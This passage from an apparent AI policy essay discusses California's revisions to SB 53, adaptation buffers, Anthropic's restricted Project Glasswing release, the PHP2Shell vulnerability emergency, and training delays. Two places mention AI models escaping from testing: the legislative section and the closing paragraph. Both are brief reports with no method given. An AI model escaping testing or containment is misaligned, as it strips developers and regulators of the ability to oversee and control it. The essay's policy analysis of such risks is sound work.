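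California then moved faster than its own timetable. The first review of SB 53's definitions is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. On 18 November 2026, the state published broader recommendations from a separate review that Newsom had ordered. Under these recommendations, listed in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum safety standards itself, independent testers would examine models during training as well as before release, companies would report more kinds of incident, and officials could order an emergency shutdown or cap the use of AI to build its own successors.

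Two bills followed on 7 December, but neither has passed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes AB 1 as building on SB 53, and SB 27 as far more aggressive. SB 27 would limit the share of computing that companies use for AI research, delay their use of new models for that research, and possibly cap the growth of capabilities. The government would adjust these limits over time, which would give California the delegated power that Newsom's veto kept out of the law in 2024.

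This episode is only partly a success for planned adaptation. Legislators returned to SB 53 very quickly, within a year of its taking effect, as Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) points out. But they were responding to dozens of incidents in which models escaped from testing, not to a gap revealed by the law's own reports. McCray and colleagues call this kind of change "reality bites back", and planned adaptation is supposed to make it less necessary. SB 53 may still have helped by giving the state definitions, an office that receives reports and a text to amend.

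### Firms, experts and missed reviews

Companies have good reason to dislike rules that keep changing. A developer may plan a training run many months ahead, and a threshold that changes partway through could make a lawful project unlawful. McCray and colleagues suggest that firms often prefer a poor but stable rule to one that disrupts their plans. Agencies have similar worries, because a rule is harder to enforce when everyone expects it to soften, and a regulator who changes course can look weak. Revising rules on a fixed timetable eases some of these problems. Applying changes only to models whose training starts afterward also helps, but it gives up some of the speed that revision was meant to provide. Differences between states add to the uncertainty, and the Reason Foundation fears that another five or ten state definitions would make compliance much harder.

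Frequent revision also gives well-organised groups more chances to influence the rule. A company can afford to send lawyers and engineers to every review, while a small campaign group may struggle to attend one. Industry lobbying weakened SB 53 before it passed, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). Few people have the technical knowledge these reviews need, and they change jobs often. Of those who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has since moved to Anthropic, an adviser to OpenAI, and another writer to the state office that receives SB 53's incident reports. These moves show how hard it would be to staff a review with people who have no connection to the companies, though they don't show that any of the three was biased.

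All five successful American programmes separated the people who assessed the evidence from those who changed the rule. Britain's AISI is already in a similar position, since it tests models but doesn't regulate them. Separation makes it harder for a company to win a favourable rule by influencing one office. But it doesn't help if the assessors depend on the companies for access to models, as AI testers largely do.

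Missed reviews are the best-documented failure, and outside pressure seems to correct it. Congress required the EPA to conduct the air-quality reviews, and lawsuits restarted them when the agency stalled. Nutrition reviews became irregular when their core funding ended. A review clause for AI would therefore need a deadline that a court can enforce and a budget that doesn't depend on the agency's other priorities. It could also set a consequence for missing the deadline, such as lowering the compute threshold by a set fraction until the agency acts. Companies that wanted a higher threshold would then have a reason to insist on the review.

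## What can delayed or restricted release achieve?

Even when a government can't write or revise a rule before a dangerous capability spreads, people can use the remaining months to prepare. For instance, software makers can repair flaws and health agencies can stockpile protective equipment. AI developers can allow more time by releasing a new model only to selected users at first, or by delaying the training of the next one.

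### Adaptation buffers

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm from a capability without changing the capability or how it spreads. For example, a company can defend against AI-written emails that trick staff into giving access to files by making staff contact details harder to find, training staff to recognise such emails, or putting false documents among the real ones so that stolen files are worth less.

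To adapt to a risk, people assess it, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it helped, then repeat the cycle. Bernardi and colleagues want developers to release models in stages so that society has more time to do this. They also suggest letting defenders use frontier models while the public has only weaker ones, so that defenders can fix flaws before attackers exploit them. But they warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond. Governments took decades to act on smoking, for example, after people widely understood its dangers.

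Toner (2025) calls this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when that capability is widely available. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Toner opposes trying to withhold a capability forever, since it keeps getting cheaper to reproduce. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

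The buffer can be lengthened if developers keep a capability private for longer or researchers forecast it sooner. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens. Some of the preparations Toner suggests, such as wider screening of DNA orders and drugs that work against many viruses, are likely to take years.

A buffer helps only if someone detects the capability early and defenders know roughly how long they have and can finish their work in that time. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short. A new technique could also suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

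### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Software security is the best test of restricted release so far, because researchers can count the flaws that people find and fix. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, it gave the model to members of a new programme, Project Glasswing, to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. The programmer Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

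According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 initial partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly two months. On 2 June the company invited about 150 more organisations.

The first two conditions for a useful buffer were largely met. Anthropic detected the model's hacking skill before release, and estimates of how far open-weight models lagged behind suggested that defenders would have several months. They got about seven months before Moonshot published the weights of a comparable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November.

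Large software makers seem to have used the time well. In a May update, Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls, had over five times as many patches as usual. Oracle was also finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

### What maintainers repaired

Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which anyone can use and which small teams often maintain. Anthropic used its models to search more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported flaws to the maintainers. The table compares the totals on Anthropic's public dashboard in November with those that Openwall (2026), a security website, recorded in May:

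| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, maintainers patched about three flaws a day while Anthropic reported about 21. At that pace they would need nearly four years to patch the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. With an extra month of restricted access, they would have patched only about 100 more.

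The security firm VulnCheck counted even fewer fixes. In November, it found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). The ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

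In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had already found a gap between the dashboard, which listed 421 patches, and the ledger, which listed 202. Garrity suspected that nobody had reviewed the ledger carefully. Timing may also explain part of the gap, because Anthropic withholds the details of each flaw until a disclosure period ends. By either count, maintainers had repaired no more than about an eighth of the reported flaws when Moonshot published its model. Neither count includes the partners' repairs to their own products or shows how many users had installed the patches.

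The main shortage was of people to check the findings. Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November, but outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of them. Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step". In October it launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan, and it has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them. In both cases, the maintainers check the results themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, received 45 reports and examined 34. Nineteen of those described no vulnerability, and six described minor ones.

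The backlog is less alarming than its size suggests. Of the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical in severity, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knew of attacks using only two. This doesn't settle whether Glasswing prevented any attacks, because patches may have come in time or attackers may have had easier ways in.

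### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, defenders had to race attackers with much less warning. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026) reports that security researchers found two critical flaws in the programming language PHP during audits that used OpenAI and Google models. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP, and the flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

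Word of the PHP2Shell vulnerability leaked before the fixes were ready. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*). The first attempted attacks came on 17 October, four days before PHP's developers released the fixes (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts. But German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*).

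SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no reports of mass exploitation as of 26 October. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful break-ins, but these were on decoy servers whose configuration favoured the attacker, and a method that works on one server may fail on another. The security firm Trail of Bits had reportedly built a much more reliable attack and kept it private. Defenders thus gained time partly because skilled people chose not to publish their work.

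Reports of break-ins followed within days. The security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks by 29 October, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026). Another firm reported that suspected Chinese attackers had breached servers affiliated with the US government. *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers had taken control of Palo Alto Networks firewalls but had not compromised any site that used WordPress, a popular system for building websites.

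Palo Alto Networks was one of the first companies with access to Mythos Preview. This may have helped it repair its own code, but its firewalls also contained PHP, which other people maintain. ThreatRoundup's *Your Firewall’s Worst Bugs Aren’t Even Its Vendor’s Code* (2026) describes a study of security notices from makers of network equipment. Of the 38 notices announcing fixes for flaws already used in attacks, 33 concerned third-party components. After PHP's developers release a fix, each manufacturer still has to rebuild its product, and each customer has to install the new version.

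Irei asks whether the industry overreacted. The small number of known break-ins doesn't show that it did, because quick patching and temporary shutdowns may have prevented others. The danger also lasted beyond October. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reports that a related flaw reopened the same route of attack in November. Attackers who broke into another manufacturer's firewalls went on to wipe servers.

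A longer warning might not have helped much. Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that PHP's small team of maintainers had known of the bug for two years. They may not have realised how dangerous it was, but a larger team would have had a better chance of finding out. Governments may therefore achieve more by paying for maintainers than by asking developers to restrict a model for another month.

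### Who gets access first

Restricted release gives an advantage to whoever the developer selects. Most of Glasswing's launch partners were large American companies, and some of them sell security products that compete with those of firms without access. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Anthropic planned to extend access to the American and allied governments before offering it more widely. A hospital outside those countries could face the same attackers with less help.

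Starting with large software makers makes good sense because one patch from Microsoft can protect its customers everywhere. A small clinic doesn't need Mythos to benefit from the patch, but it needs someone to install it. Alspach notes in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) that an organisation's size may greatly affect how quickly it can respond. Early access for large software makers also doesn't help with software that a clinic has written or configured itself, unless the clinic or its contractor has access too.

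Anthropic has since set up three levels of access that security teams can apply for. Wider access helps more defenders, but it also gives attackers more accounts to steal. A developer could limit that risk by running the model itself and sharing only the results, as Anthropic did with open-source projects, but then it has to find enough people to check those results.

### Slowing development itself

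Anthropic has also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The aim was to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.

In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5–7% of the six weeks.

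One reason a delay can achieve so little is that it doesn't bind other developers. In a simple case where the leading developer waits and nobody else does:

time gained = the smaller of D and L

A company that delays release on its own can postpone the first dangerous model by no more than its lead over its nearest rival. If it has a ten-day lead and waits six weeks, it gains only ten days, because the rival then releases one first. A company that isn't in the lead gains no time by waiting. Research that continues during the delay reduces the effect further. An agreement among all the leading developers, such as the common limits that Pachocki has proposed, could gain much more time.

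The estimate of two to three days doesn't measure what Anthropic achieves during the six weeks. If better security prevented someone from stealing a model's weights, the delay could be worth far more than a few days, since a theft could end the adaptation buffer immediately. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the security work will prevent a theft.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that aims to make AI more capable. Amodei describes this as an experiment. If a new model would make that research 20% faster, waiting two weeks to use it would lose the equivalent of 2.8 days of work at the old speed. The wait would give staff time to look for faults before relying on the model to help build its successor.

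Slower training can also leave defenders with less warning. If Anthropic trains its next model six weeks later, it learns what that model can do six weeks later. If open-weight developers keep their pace, defenders will have less time to prepare before open-weight models catch up. If those developers mostly copy the leaders, they will slow down too, and defenders will have about as much time as before. Restricted release is therefore the better way to prepare for misuse, because the developer can study the capability early while delaying its spread. Slower training is more useful against models that are dangerous inside the company, such as those that escape during testing, because restricting customers' access does not contain them.
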